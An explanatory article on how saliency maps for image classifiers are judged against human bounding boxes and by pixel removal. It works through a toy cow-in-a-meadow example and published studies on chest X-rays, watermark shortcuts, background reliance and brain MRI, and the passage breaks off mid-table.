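# Judging saliency maps by human bounding boxes and by pixel removal

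## What a saliency map claims and why it is hard to check

A saliency map gives each pixel or patch of an image a score that is meant to show how much that part mattered to an image classifier's output. Software usually draws the scores as a heat map over the image. (Vision scientists also use the term for a map of where people look first.) *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) reports that in mammography, people usually take a bright area that coincides with the lesion as a sign that the classifier based its decision on the cancer. They may be right, but the classifier may instead have relied on another part of the image, and people can't tell which it was by looking at the map.

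### The classifier and its class score

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a number for every label on a fixed list, such as cow, sheep and bus. The input is also numeric, with one brightness value per pixel, or three values per pixel if the image is in colour. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which perform a long series of simple arithmetic operations using constants called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many labelled images until the outputs mostly match the labels.

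The number for the label under study is the class score. It comes in two forms. The raw value, or logit, can be any number at all. A final step called softmax turns the logits of all the classes into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over every class. It matters whether a map explains the logit or the probability, because the probability of "cow" can rise when the logit of "sheep" falls, even if the logit of "cow" stays the same. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits for this reason.

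### How methods make maps

An attribution method takes a classifier, an image and a class and produces a saliency map. Gradient methods rate each pixel by how much the class score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. Class-activation methods take the grids of detected features that a late layer of the network computes, weight each by its influence on the class score, and add them into one coarse map. Perturbation methods hide parts of the image and record how far the class score drops.

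Each approach has many variants. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a black image to the real one. Grad-CAM is the best-known class-activation method. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) applied it to networks whose last suitable layer has only 14 by 14 cells, so the map has to be stretched to fit the photograph. Occlusion slides a patch across the image. Jaheen blurred a window 12.5 mm wide and moved it over the mammogram in 6 mm steps. RISE repeatedly hides random parts of the image, and LIME hides whole regions and fits a linear formula to the resulting scores.

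The reasoning behind the gradient map shows what such a map can and cannot tell. Simonyan and colleagues began with a classifier so simple that its class score is a weighted sum of the pixels,

$$S_c(I) = w_c \cdot I + b_c$$

where $I$ is the image written out as a list of pixel values, $w_c$ holds one weight per pixel and $b_c$ is a constant. In that case one can read the importance of each pixel off the size of its weight. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to any given image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient. The map therefore marks the pixels that need the least change to move the score the most.

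The pixels whose change would most affect the score are not always the ones that produced it, even in the simple classifier. If a black pixel, with value zero, has a large weight, brightening it would change the score a lot, so its gradient is large. But its weight times its value is zero, so it adds nothing to the score the image actually received. Both the gradient and this product can reasonably be called the pixel's "importance".

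### Why there is no answer key

The owner of a classifier can inspect every weight in it, but the weights are hard to interpret because there are so many and the work is spread across them. In the network of Simonyan and colleagues, which sorts images into 1,000 classes, the last layer alone has about four million weights, because it connects 4,096 units to 1,000 outputs. A single unit also does not reliably stand for a single thing. *SPADE* (Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues, 2023) cites a unit that responds equally strongly to car shields and cat paws. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that one could call the complete description of the network, which nobody can read, its only fully faithful explanation.

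A saliency map reduces all this to one number per pixel, and for some classifiers no set of such numbers is right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out that using heat maps as explanations assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently, though they do not necessarily endorse that assumption. Suppose a classifier gives "car" a high score if it detects either headlight. Hiding one headlight leaves the score unchanged, but hiding both makes it collapse. A score of zero for the left headlight is wrong, and so is a score equal to the whole drop, because the right headlight would deserve the same and the total would be twice the drop. Splitting the credit evenly is reasonable, but only as a convention.

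With no known correct map to use as a reference, researchers have sometimes checked one map against another. Selvaraju and colleagues treated occlusion maps as the standard for faithfulness and compared rankings on 2,510 images. Grad-CAM had a rank correlation of 0.254 with occlusion (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), while the older class-activation method that it generalises had 0.208. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful. The comparison supports this conclusion only as far as the occlusion maps are right, and a correlation of 0.254 leaves most of the ranking unexplained.

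Methods often disagree far more than a user would expect. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, compared the maps that different methods produced for the same classifier and image, across 1,000 photographs. The average correlation between maps was 48% for ResNet-50 and 22% for ConvNeXt-tiny, both common networks. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found almost no rank correlation (0.001) between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. LIME and a similar method, KernelSHAP, agreed much better, at 0.8977. Krishna and colleagues suspect that much of the difference arises because these two methods score a limited number of regions, while the gradient methods score every pixel. LIME and KernelSHAP also work in much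 the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. In a separate survey, 86% of responses about how to settle such conflicts amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing what to do.

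Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, trace part of the disagreement to choices built into each method that its users rarely see: which reference image stands for "nothing there", which path leads from that reference to the real image, and which altered images count as neighbours. Integrated Gradients with a black reference and occlusion with a blurred window measure different quantities, so they think the question of which map is correct is usually ill-posed. This is a fair but limited defence of the methods. Someone who looks at a heat map of a mammogram wants to know what the classifier used, and two maps with unrelated rankings cannot both be good guides to that.

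### Faithfulness and plausibility

A saliency map can be good in two separate ways. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the classifier used, and plausibility is how well it agrees with what a person would consider important. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction earlier for language systems and complained that many papers confused the two. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), a study of breast MRI, gives a strict definition for images, under which a faithful explanation picks out all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

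A faithful map reflects the classifier as it is, including its mistakes. The classifier that Poolpol and colleagues studied chose correctly between no lesion, benign and malignant in only 57% of its test cases. A map can still be faithful when the classifier's answer is wrong, and if that answer came from an irrelevant corner of the scan, the faithful map will look absurd because it highlights that corner.

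Selvaraju and colleagues give a case in which an odd-looking map was useful. They trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 images for each word from a popular image search engine. In those results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the classifier mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. After they added male nurses and female doctors to the training images, accuracy went from 82% at test time to 90% on a more balanced test set. The improvement doesn't prove that the maps were faithful, because more varied training images might have helped whatever the maps showed, but the classifier's errors are consistent with the maps. An evaluator who expected to see stethoscopes and white coats highlighted would have rated these maps poorly.

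A plausible but unfaithful map is dangerous because it reassures people about a classifier that deserves suspicion, and they can't detect the problem by looking at the map. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need it. They extend the objection to labels that people supply in advance, since these reflect human ideas of what the model should do. A map can also outline the object neatly while depending little on the classifier. Poolpol and colleagues observe that a heat map may overlap a lesion because of the image's structure or how it was prepared, and they cite experiments by Adebayo and colleagues in which some saliency methods were insensitive to the classifier's parameters.

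### Two substitutes for the missing answer

Evaluators who cannot compare a map with the truth compare it with something else. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues name the two usual substitutes and the main weakness of each:

- A box test checks whether the map agrees with a region that a person has marked around the object, but a poor result may reflect a classifier that relies on a spurious cue rather than a bad map.
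- A removal test takes out or puts back the pixels that the map ranks highest and checks whether the class score changes, but an image with pixels missing is an out-of-distribution input, on which the classifier's behaviour is poorly defined.

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the label in the data but is not part of the labelled object, such as the meadow behind a cow or a watermark in the corner of a photograph. An out-of-distribution input is unlike those the classifier learned from, typically something like a photograph with a third of its pixels painted black. Neither training nor testing gives us reason to trust the classifier's output on such an input.

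A box test measures plausibility, and its result is evidence of faithfulness only if the classifier relies on the object. A removal test is more direct because it runs the classifier, but it does so on a kind of image that may have been absent from training. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues relied mainly on a different check, in which they planted emoji in the images so that they would know the important pixels in advance.

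### A cow in a meadow

An invented classifier with a known answer can show what each kind of test rewards. Its input is a photograph of a cow in a meadow, divided into a 3 by 3 grid of patches. The cow's head fills the centre patch and its body fills the patch to the right. With no patches present, the class score for "cow" is 0.05. Each patch adds a fixed amount, regardless of which other patches are present, and the full image scores 0.95.

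| Patch | Adds to the class score | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head (centre) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| Body (right of centre) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| First grass patch | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second grass patch | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Each of the other five | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This classifier has learned a spurious cue. The grass adds 0.60 to the score and the animal 0.30, presumably because most cows in the training photographs stood in fields.

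Map A gives each patch its true contribution, so it is faithful by construction. Its scores add up to 0.90, the difference between the model's output on the full image and on the empty one, a property that Sarpong and Commey list as completeness. Map B puts all of its score on the cow. Its other seven patches tie at zero, but a removal test needs a definite order, and breaking the tie puts the two grass patches last, behind the five that add nothing. Map B is plausible but badly unfaithful, because it ranks the patch that matters most last. A person who saw the photograph and both maps, but not the column of true contributions, would probably prefer Map B.

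The example is simpler than a real photograph in two ways. Its patches contribute independently, unlike the headlights above. A patch can also be absent and contribute nothing, whereas pixels removed from a real photograph must be replaced with other values.

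## How to score a map against human bounding boxes

A person asked to mark the cow in the example would draw a box around the head and the body, two of the nine patches. Testing a saliency map against a region like this takes four steps:

1. Choose images in which people have marked the objects, either with boxes or with outlines that follow the object's edge.
2. For each image, compute the map for the labelled class.
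3. Score the map against the marked region.
4. Score some trivial controls in the same way. A trivial control is a map that ignores the classifier, such as a blob in the middle of the image.

The result means little without the fourth step, because a blob in the middle often does well.

### Choosing the images and preparing the maps

Object size strongly affects box tests. If the cow fills 80% of the photograph, a pixel picked at random lands on it 80% of the time. In *Score-CAM*, which introduced the class-activation method of that name, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) noticed that the object often fills most of the picture in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They therefore dropped every image in which the object took up more than half the area. For convenience, they also kept only images with a single box for the labelled class. They tested on 500 images picked at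 random from those that remained.

The evaluator also has to decide what to do when the classifier is wrong. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) computed the map for the class people had labelled, even if the classifier chose another. This keeps the classifier's accuracy out of the score, but some of the maps then explain a class that the classifier rejected. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared methods only on correctly detected objects. An evaluator with enough images can report separate scores for those the classifier got right and those it got wrong.

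Raw maps usually need processing before scoring, and this can change the result. A gradient map of a colour photograph has three values per pixel, one for each colour. Zhang and colleagues used the largest absolute value, because the mean gave lower scores. They also blurred the gradient maps, which helped slightly. They used a separate set of images to choose which network layer their own method took its maps from. Settling all such choices on separate images is good practice, because otherwise the method tuned most on the test images has an unfair advantage.

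In the formulas below, $M_i$ is the map's score at pixel $i$, $N$ is the number of pixels, and $B$ is the set of pixels in the marked region. If the image contains several objects of the labelled class, $B$ includes the marked pixels of all of them.

### The pointing game

Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game, which uses only the map's highest-scoring pixel,

$$i^* = \arg\max_i M_i$$

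It counts a hit if $i^*$ lies in $B$, or within a small tolerance of it, and a miss otherwise. The accuracy for one class is

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

Zhang and colleagues then averaged over classes, which gives a rare class as much weight as a common one.

The 15-pixel tolerance is meant to be fair to coarse maps. One of the methods tested produced maps only 7 cells across for images 224 pixels across, so each cell covers 32 pixels and the peak can easily fall just outside the object. But the tolerance helps much more with small objects than with large ones. Adding 15 pixels on every side quadruples the area of a box 30 pixels square, but increases the area of a box 200 pixels square by only about a third.

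The pointing game uses only the map's peak. A map can score a hit with its peak on the cow's ear and most of its remaining score on the sky. If there are five cows, pointing at one is enough. This suited Zhang and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a map could pick out the right kind of object in a crowded scene, not whether it covered the whole object.

They used 4,952 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, which has boxes, and 40,137 from MS COCO, for which they used outlines. As a control, they pointed at the centre of every image. They also reported results for a difficult subset, in which the labelled objects cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one object of another class is present. These are some of their accuracies, in percent, for a network called GoogleNet:

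| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. Contrastive Excitation Backprop, which Zhang and colleagues proposed, also works backwards through the network, and it subtracts the evidence against the class from the evidence for it.

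The centre control does well on VOC because people tend to photograph things in the middle of the frame. The gradient's accuracy of 79.3% is only about 10 points better than using no map at all. Its lead grows to about 19 points on the difficult images, so those images separate real methods from the control much better. With another network, CNN-S, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% on VOC, which is worse than always pointing at the centre. Without the control, a reader would probably take that score as a sign that the maps worked.

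### Relevance mass

Wang and colleagues objected that the pointing game throws away everything except one pixel. They proposed the energy-based pointing game, or relevance mass, which is the share of the map's positive score that lies in the marked region:

$$\text{Mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} \max(M_i, 0)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(M_i, 0)}$$

Score-CAM put 63.7% of its score inside the box on average, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM and 36.3% for RISE. Wang and colleagues listed eight methods but no trivial control, which makes the lower figures hard to interpret. A map with the same score everywhere has a relevance mass equal to the box's share of the image. That share could be up to 50% in their sample, so RISE might have done no better than a uniform map.

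Relevance mass also depends on where the map's zero lies. Suppose we add 0.1 to all nine patches of Map B, the plausible map from the cow example. The patches' ranking stays the same, but the cow now has 1.2 of the total 1.9, so the relevance mass falls from 100% to 63%. This may partly explain RISE's low figure, because RISE averages the class scores of partly hidden images and so gives even irrelevant pixels some positive score.

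The measure doesn't depend on how the score is spread inside the region, so a map that marks only one ear can get 100%. It also counts everything in a box as part of the object, including the grass between a cow's legs. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that outlines would be more accurate. If the annotator boxed only one of two similar cows, a map that gives both cows equal credit gets 50% at most.

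Researchers still use both measures. Gu and colleagues reported them side by side for object detectors, which output a box as well as a label. A box test suits a detector better than a classifier because the map is meant to explain the box too. On MS COCO, D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors, hit the object 95% of the time but had a relevance mass of only 18.5%. Another method, ODAM, hit the object 54% of the time and had a relevance mass of 20.3%. The two measures rank these methods in opposite orders, so a paper that reported only one measure could make either method look better.

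### Intersection over union

To check whether a map covers the whole object, the evaluator can turn the map into a region and measure the overlap. Let $T$ be the set of pixels whose score exceeds a threshold $t$. The intersection over union is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|T \cap B|}{|T \cup B|}$$

It equals 1 if the two regions match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. When people have marked the object with a box, evaluators often replace $T$ with the smallest box that contains $T$.

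The measure ignores differences between scores on the same side of the threshold, and the choice of threshold can decide the result. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at a multiple of the map's mean score and chose the best multiple for each method on separate images. The best multiple was 5 for the gradient and 0 for Contrastive Excitation Backprop, so using the same multiple for all the methods would have put some at a disadvantage. If the image has two cows far apart, the smallest box around $T$ also includes everything between them.

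Zhang and colleagues ran this test on about 50,000 ImageNet photographs and counted an error when the overlap (IoU) was below 0.5. Contrastive Excitation Backprop, the clear winner of the pointing game, had an error rate of 57.0%, compared with 41.6% for the gradient. Excitation Backprop without the contrastive subtraction did best, at 38.7%. They explain that the contrastive version usually marks only the most distinctive part of an object, which is ideal for the pointing game but covers too little of the object for this test. We can't tell from either result which map is more faithful, because a classifier may well rely on just the distinctive part.

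### Average precision per pixel

Average precision avoids the choice of a threshold by using all of them. The evaluator sorts the pixels from the highest score to the lowest. Precision $P_k$ is the fraction of the top $k$ pixels that lie in the marked region, and recall $R_k$ is the fraction of the region that those $k$ pixels cover. Then

$$\text{AP} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (R_k - R_{k-1})\, P_k$$

with $R_0 = 0$. Tied pixels enter the sum together, as a single step. The result is also known as the area under the precision-recall curve, although some software computes that area slightly differently.

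Average precision uses the whole ranking of pixels but ignores the distances between their scores. Adding a constant to the map, which changed the relevance mass so much, has no effect on it. The size of the region matters a lot, because a random ranking scores about $|B|/N$. If pneumonia covers a fifth of one X-ray and a small nodule covers a hundredth of another, the chance levels are 0.20 and 0.01, so the raw average precision scores are not comparable.

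A map's score also depends on whether the human annotation is a box or an outline. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, point out that a box is an easier target because it has a simple shape and contains every pixel of the corresponding outline. In their networks, Grad-CAM started from a grid of 10 by 10 cells. A map that coarse inevitably extends past a thin, irregular outline, but less of it falls outside a box.

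### The cow example scored

The two maps of the cow photograph show how these measures behave when the true contribution of each patch is known. Map A matches those contributions, and Map B puts all its weight on the cow. The table adds two trivial controls. One is a centred blob, with 0.6 on the centre patch and 0.1 on each of the four patches that share an edge with it. The other is a uniform map. The pointing game here has no tolerance.

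| Measure | Map A (faithful) | Map B (plausible) | Centred blob | Uniform map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | miss | hit | hit | 22% chance of a hit |
| Relevance mass | 33% | 100% | 70% | 22% |
| IoU, threshold at half the maximum | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| IoU, threshold at a tenth of the maximum | 0.50 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Average precision | 0.50 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.22 |

Map A misses in the pointing game because its highest score is on a patch of grass. Its relevance mass is 33% because the cow contributes 0.30 of the 0.90 that the patches add to the class score. These are the correct results for a map of a classifier that relies mostly on the background. Map B gets a perfect score on every row although it is badly wrong about the classifier.

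The blob, which would look the same for any photograph and any classifier, beats Map A on every row except IoU at the lower threshold. At half the maximum, Map A keeps only the grass patch and scores zero, while at a tenth it also keeps the head, the body and the second grass patch. An evaluator could put either map ahead by trying several thresholds and reporting only one.

### Trivial controls on chest X-rays

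A good trivial control uses whatever is predictable about the images. In photographs, the object tends to be near the centre. In chest X-rays, the lungs are always in roughly the same place, so Arun and colleagues averaged all the marked regions in their training and validation images and used this average mask as the "map" for every test image.

They tested eight attribution methods on classifiers for two conditions. For pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall, radiology data with outlines were available. For pneumonia there were boxes. They also trained separate networks on the marked regions themselves, to see how well a program could do if its job was to find the abnormality. The average precision of the best and worst methods, with the two references, was:

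| Map | Pneumothorax (outlines) | Pneumonia (boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients (worst) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI (best) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which divides the image into regions and ranks them using Integrated Gradients, was the only method significantly better on either condition than the average mask, a fixed picture of where the abnormality usually is. Although the other methods' maps differ from patient to patient, Grad-CAM and two others were not significantly different from the mask at locating pneumothorax, and the remaining four were significantly worse.

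The control also shows that XRAI's higher score for pneumonia than for pneumothorax comes mostly from an easier target. XRAI's average precision is more than twice as high for pneumonia, but the average mask's score rises even more, so XRAI's lead over the mask falls from 0.082 for pneumothorax to 0.054 for pneumonia. Results also varied widely between patients. The standard deviation of XRAI's pneumothorax score was 0.240, larger than the mean, so an evaluator should report the spread along with the average.

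The networks trained to locate the abnormality serve as an upper reference, and all the saliency methods scored significantly lower. Arun and colleagues sensibly recommend using such a network whenever the goal is to find the abnormality. The gap is weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent what the classifier uses, because a classifier trained only on labels can use anything in the image that helps, such as a chest tube that lies mostly outside the outline. Where experts disagree about the edge of a lesion, a second expert's outline is another useful upper reference, because a map shouldn't be expected to match one person's outline perfectly.

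### Replacing the classifier with random weights

A map can beat the centre and the average mask even if it depends only on the photograph and not on the classifier. For example, an edge detector, a program that highlights sharp changes in brightness, will outline a cow against a plain sky without using a classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some attribution methods produce maps strikingly similar to an edge detector's. Wang and colleagues left one such method, Guided Backprop, out of their relevance-mass comparison for this reason.

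Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test of whether a saliency map depends on what the classifier has learned. They kept the image and the saliency method fixed while replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and computed a new map at each stage. A map that depends on what the classifier learned should change a lot. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change, but Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map.

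Even with several layers randomised, the outline of a bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients map. The map's rank correlation with the original stayed high when the signs of the scores were ignored, but fell to about zero almost immediately when the signs were kept. This is partly because Integrated Gradients multiplies a gradient by the image, so the image remains visible even when the gradient is random. Someone who looks only at the heat map could easily mistake it for a real explanation.

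They also shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them, so that the networks did no better than chance on new images. For handwritten digits, Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Its map would have scored well against a box around the digit, although the network had learned nothing useful about digits.

Arun and colleagues applied the weight check to their X-ray classifiers. They measured the similarity between maps from the trained and the fully randomised network using SSIM, an index on which 1 means identical images and 0 means no structural similarity. A method passed if this similarity was lower than the average similarity between maps of two different patients. XRAI, the only method that beat the average mask, failed for both conditions, with 0.814 against a limit of 0.631 for pneumothorax and 0.723 against 0.646 for pneumonia. A likely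 reason is that XRAI takes the shapes of its regions from the image, so they stay the same whatever the weights are.

The result of this check depends on the pass mark, just as IoU results depend on the threshold. Grad-CAM passed for pneumothorax by only 0.430 to 0.435. Guided Backprop passed for pneumothorax by a similarly small margin, but only once every layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM passed comfortably. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had found that the maps from both guided methods barely change. The two studies used different images and criteria, so an evaluator should publish the similarities as well as the verdicts.

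The most informative randomisation check for box tests is to score the randomised network's maps against the same boxes, which Arun and colleagues also did. On pneumonia, XRAI, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had higher average precision with trained weights than with random ones, so XRAI's score depended partly on the classifier. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop showed no significant difference, and SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients did better with random weights. These last four methods' agreement with the boxes therefore cannot be evidence that the classifier had learned to rely on the lungs.

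*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), a shorter paper from the same group, used the Dice score, a measure of overlap closely related to IoU, on the same collection of pneumonia images. Randomising the classifier's weights considerably reduced Grad-CAM's overlap with the boxes, but did not significantly reduce the overlap for the plain gradient or XRAI. This conflicts with the average-precision results for those two methods, so whether a box score depends on the classifier can vary with the measure used.

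## How spurious correlations distort bounding-box scores

Scoring a randomised network's saliency maps against the same boxes shows whether the box score depends on what the classifier learned, but not whether the classifier learned to rely on the object. If it relies on the background instead, the box score can favour a wrong map, as it did with the two maps of the cow.

### Two classifiers and two methods

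Suppose two classifiers both give the photograph of the cow a class score of 0.95. In the grass classifier from the earlier example, the grass adds 0.60 and the animal 0.30. The cow classifier ignores the grass. It gives an empty image 0.05, and the cow's head adds 0.54 and its body 0.36.

Suppose there are also two attribution methods. One always gives each patch its true contribution. The other always produces Map B, the outline of the animal, regardless of the classifier. These are the relevance masses for a box around the cow:

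| | Method that gives true contributions | Method that always outlines the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Cow classifier | 100% | 100% |
| Grass classifier | 33% | 100% |

The two methods produce the same map for the cow classifier, apart from its scale, so the outlining method is right only by coincidence. For the grass classifier, they produce Maps A and B, with the same scores as before. The outlining method never scores worse than the correct one, so an evaluator who picks methods by their box scores will tend to pick methods that ignore the classifier.

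A single score is also hard to interpret. A relevance mass of 33% could come from a correct map of the grass classifier or a bad map of the cow classifier, and a score of 100% fits three of the four cells. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues pointed out this weakness of box tests.

Comparing attribution methods on the same classifier does not always avoid the problem, even though what the classifier relies on is then the same for every method. Both scores in the bottom row come from the same classifier, and they rank the methods in the wrong order.

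### Horses and a watermark

This matters because classifiers often don't rely on the object. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a real counterpart of the grass classifier. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, relied on the facial expressions of the people asking the questions.

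Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, one of the photograph collections used for the original pointing game. One was a deep network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the image statistically and applies a simple weighted sum to the summary. The two were about equally good at picking out photographs of horses, with average precisions of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. (Here average precision ranks whole photographs by class score, not pixels.)

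Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to make a map for each classifier. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright watermark. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one. To test whether the watermark mattered, they edited the images. When they removed it from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output barely changed. When they added it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "horse".

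The edits confirm that the watermark in the corner mattered most to the prediction, as the map indicated. The pointing game would still count this map as a miss, because the watermark lies outside the box around the horse. A map that outlined the horse would count as a hit, even though it would not show that the model relies on the watermark.

Besides using the watermark, the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the photograph, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". The deep network needed square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they inspected the maps by eye, and found it only with a program that groups similar maps. Changing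 the padding strongly affected the network's output.

### How much classifiers rely on backgrounds

Unlike watermarks, which happen to appear in particular collections, backgrounds appear in nearly every photograph. To measure their influence, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, with 450 test images per class. They cut out the object in each image with a segmentation program and pasted it onto the background of another photograph, either from the same class or from a class picked at random.

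The relevant comparison is between the images with same-class backgrounds and those with random backgrounds, because both sets contain marks left by cutting and pasting. A ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes got 96.3% right on the original photographs, 89.9% with backgrounds from the same class and 75.6% with random backgrounds. The first drop, of about 6 points, comes at least partly from the editing. The further drop of 14.3 points comes from losing a background that matched the label. This second drop was between 13 and 22 points across all the networks trained on the nine classes, and between 6 and 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet.

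Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on images with the object removed. These networks classified about 40–50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. This shows that backgrounds contain useful information, but not that a network trained on ordinary photographs uses it. The results with swapped backgrounds are better evidence that it does.

A network trained on the original photographs classified about 35% of the images correctly when they were whole but incorrectly once the object had a random background. Xiao and colleagues say the network needs the background for these images. That may overstate it, because some of the errors could come from the pasting or from a new background that suggests another class. But we can take the figure at face value to estimate its effect on a box test. If a classifier behaved like the grass classifier on 35% of photographs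 and like the cow classifier on the rest, a perfectly faithful method would have an average relevance mass of about 77%, and a method that scored 90% would be less faithful.

Better networks reduce the problem but do not remove it. The more accurate ImageNet networks in the study were less easily misled by a wrong background, but they were also better at classifying from the background alone. In a worst-case test, Xiao and colleagues searched for the backgrounds that most misled a network trained on the nine classes. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that changed the network's answer to the background's class.

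More recent models can differ widely in how much they depend on backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 33,000 images with varied backgrounds. For one class, the ViT-B/32 version lost 80% of its accuracy, while ViT-B/16 lost only 20%. Most classes behaved similarly across versions, and the paper attributes the effect mainly to the classes and the data. A saliency method could therefore be equally faithful for two classes, or for two versions of the same model, and still get very different box scores.

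*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) studied classifiers built from image generators. Such a classifier adds noise to an image and picks the label whose description best helps the generator restore it. Because the classifier adds up the restoration errors over every pixel, a large background can outweigh a small object. With the background removed, the diffusion classifier got 81.30% of images right, below its accuracy on the originals, while the baseline classifier got 97.14%, almost the same as on the originals. Heat maps of the diffusion classifier's errors were concentrated on the background even in unaltered images. A saliency map with a low box score may therefore well be correct for the diffusion classifier, but would be much more suspect for the baseline.

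### Training for consistent maps of brain tumours

Researchers who train classifiers to produce better maps often report a higher box score as evidence of success. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, checked whether removal tests improve as well. They used a public collection of 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients, in which radiologists had outlined the tumours. The collection contains 708 slices with meningiomas, 1,426 with gliomas and 930 with pituitary tumours, divided about equally between three viewing directions, according to *Weakly-supervised segmentation using inherently-explainable classification models* (2022).

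The classifier, a ResNet-50, had to name the type of tumour. Akter and colleagues trained one version in the usual way and another with an extra requirement called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency. Under this requirement, if one flips or crops the image, the Grad-CAM map should flip or crop in the same way. Let $a_i$ be the map of image $i$ after the flip or crop, and let $b_i$ be the map that Grad-CAM produces when the image itself has been flipped or cropped. The extra penalty for image $i$ is

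$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(a_i, b_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\text{sim}(a_i, b_j)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity between two maps, the sum runs over all the images in the batch, and $\tau$ is a constant set to 0.5. The penalty is small when $a_i$ resembles $b_i$ more than it resembles the maps of other images. Training minimised the usual classification error plus 0.25 times the sum of these penalties. The penalty doesn't use the tumour outlines, so it could also be small for a map that consistently followed some other feature of the slice.

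Akter and colleagues divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn, after training on the other four. They kept all of a patient's slices in the same group, so a classifier could not do well by recognising a patient from training. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the five groups. The last three rows are removal tests. Insertion puts pixels back, deletion takes them out, and IROF (iterative removal of features) removes whole regions at a time.

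| Measure | Usual training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% ± 1.91 | 94.87% ± 1.56 |
| Pointing game | 27.24% ± 3.76 | 36.02% ± 4.00 |
| Relevance mass | 11.17% ± 1.60 | 18.01% ± 2.70 |
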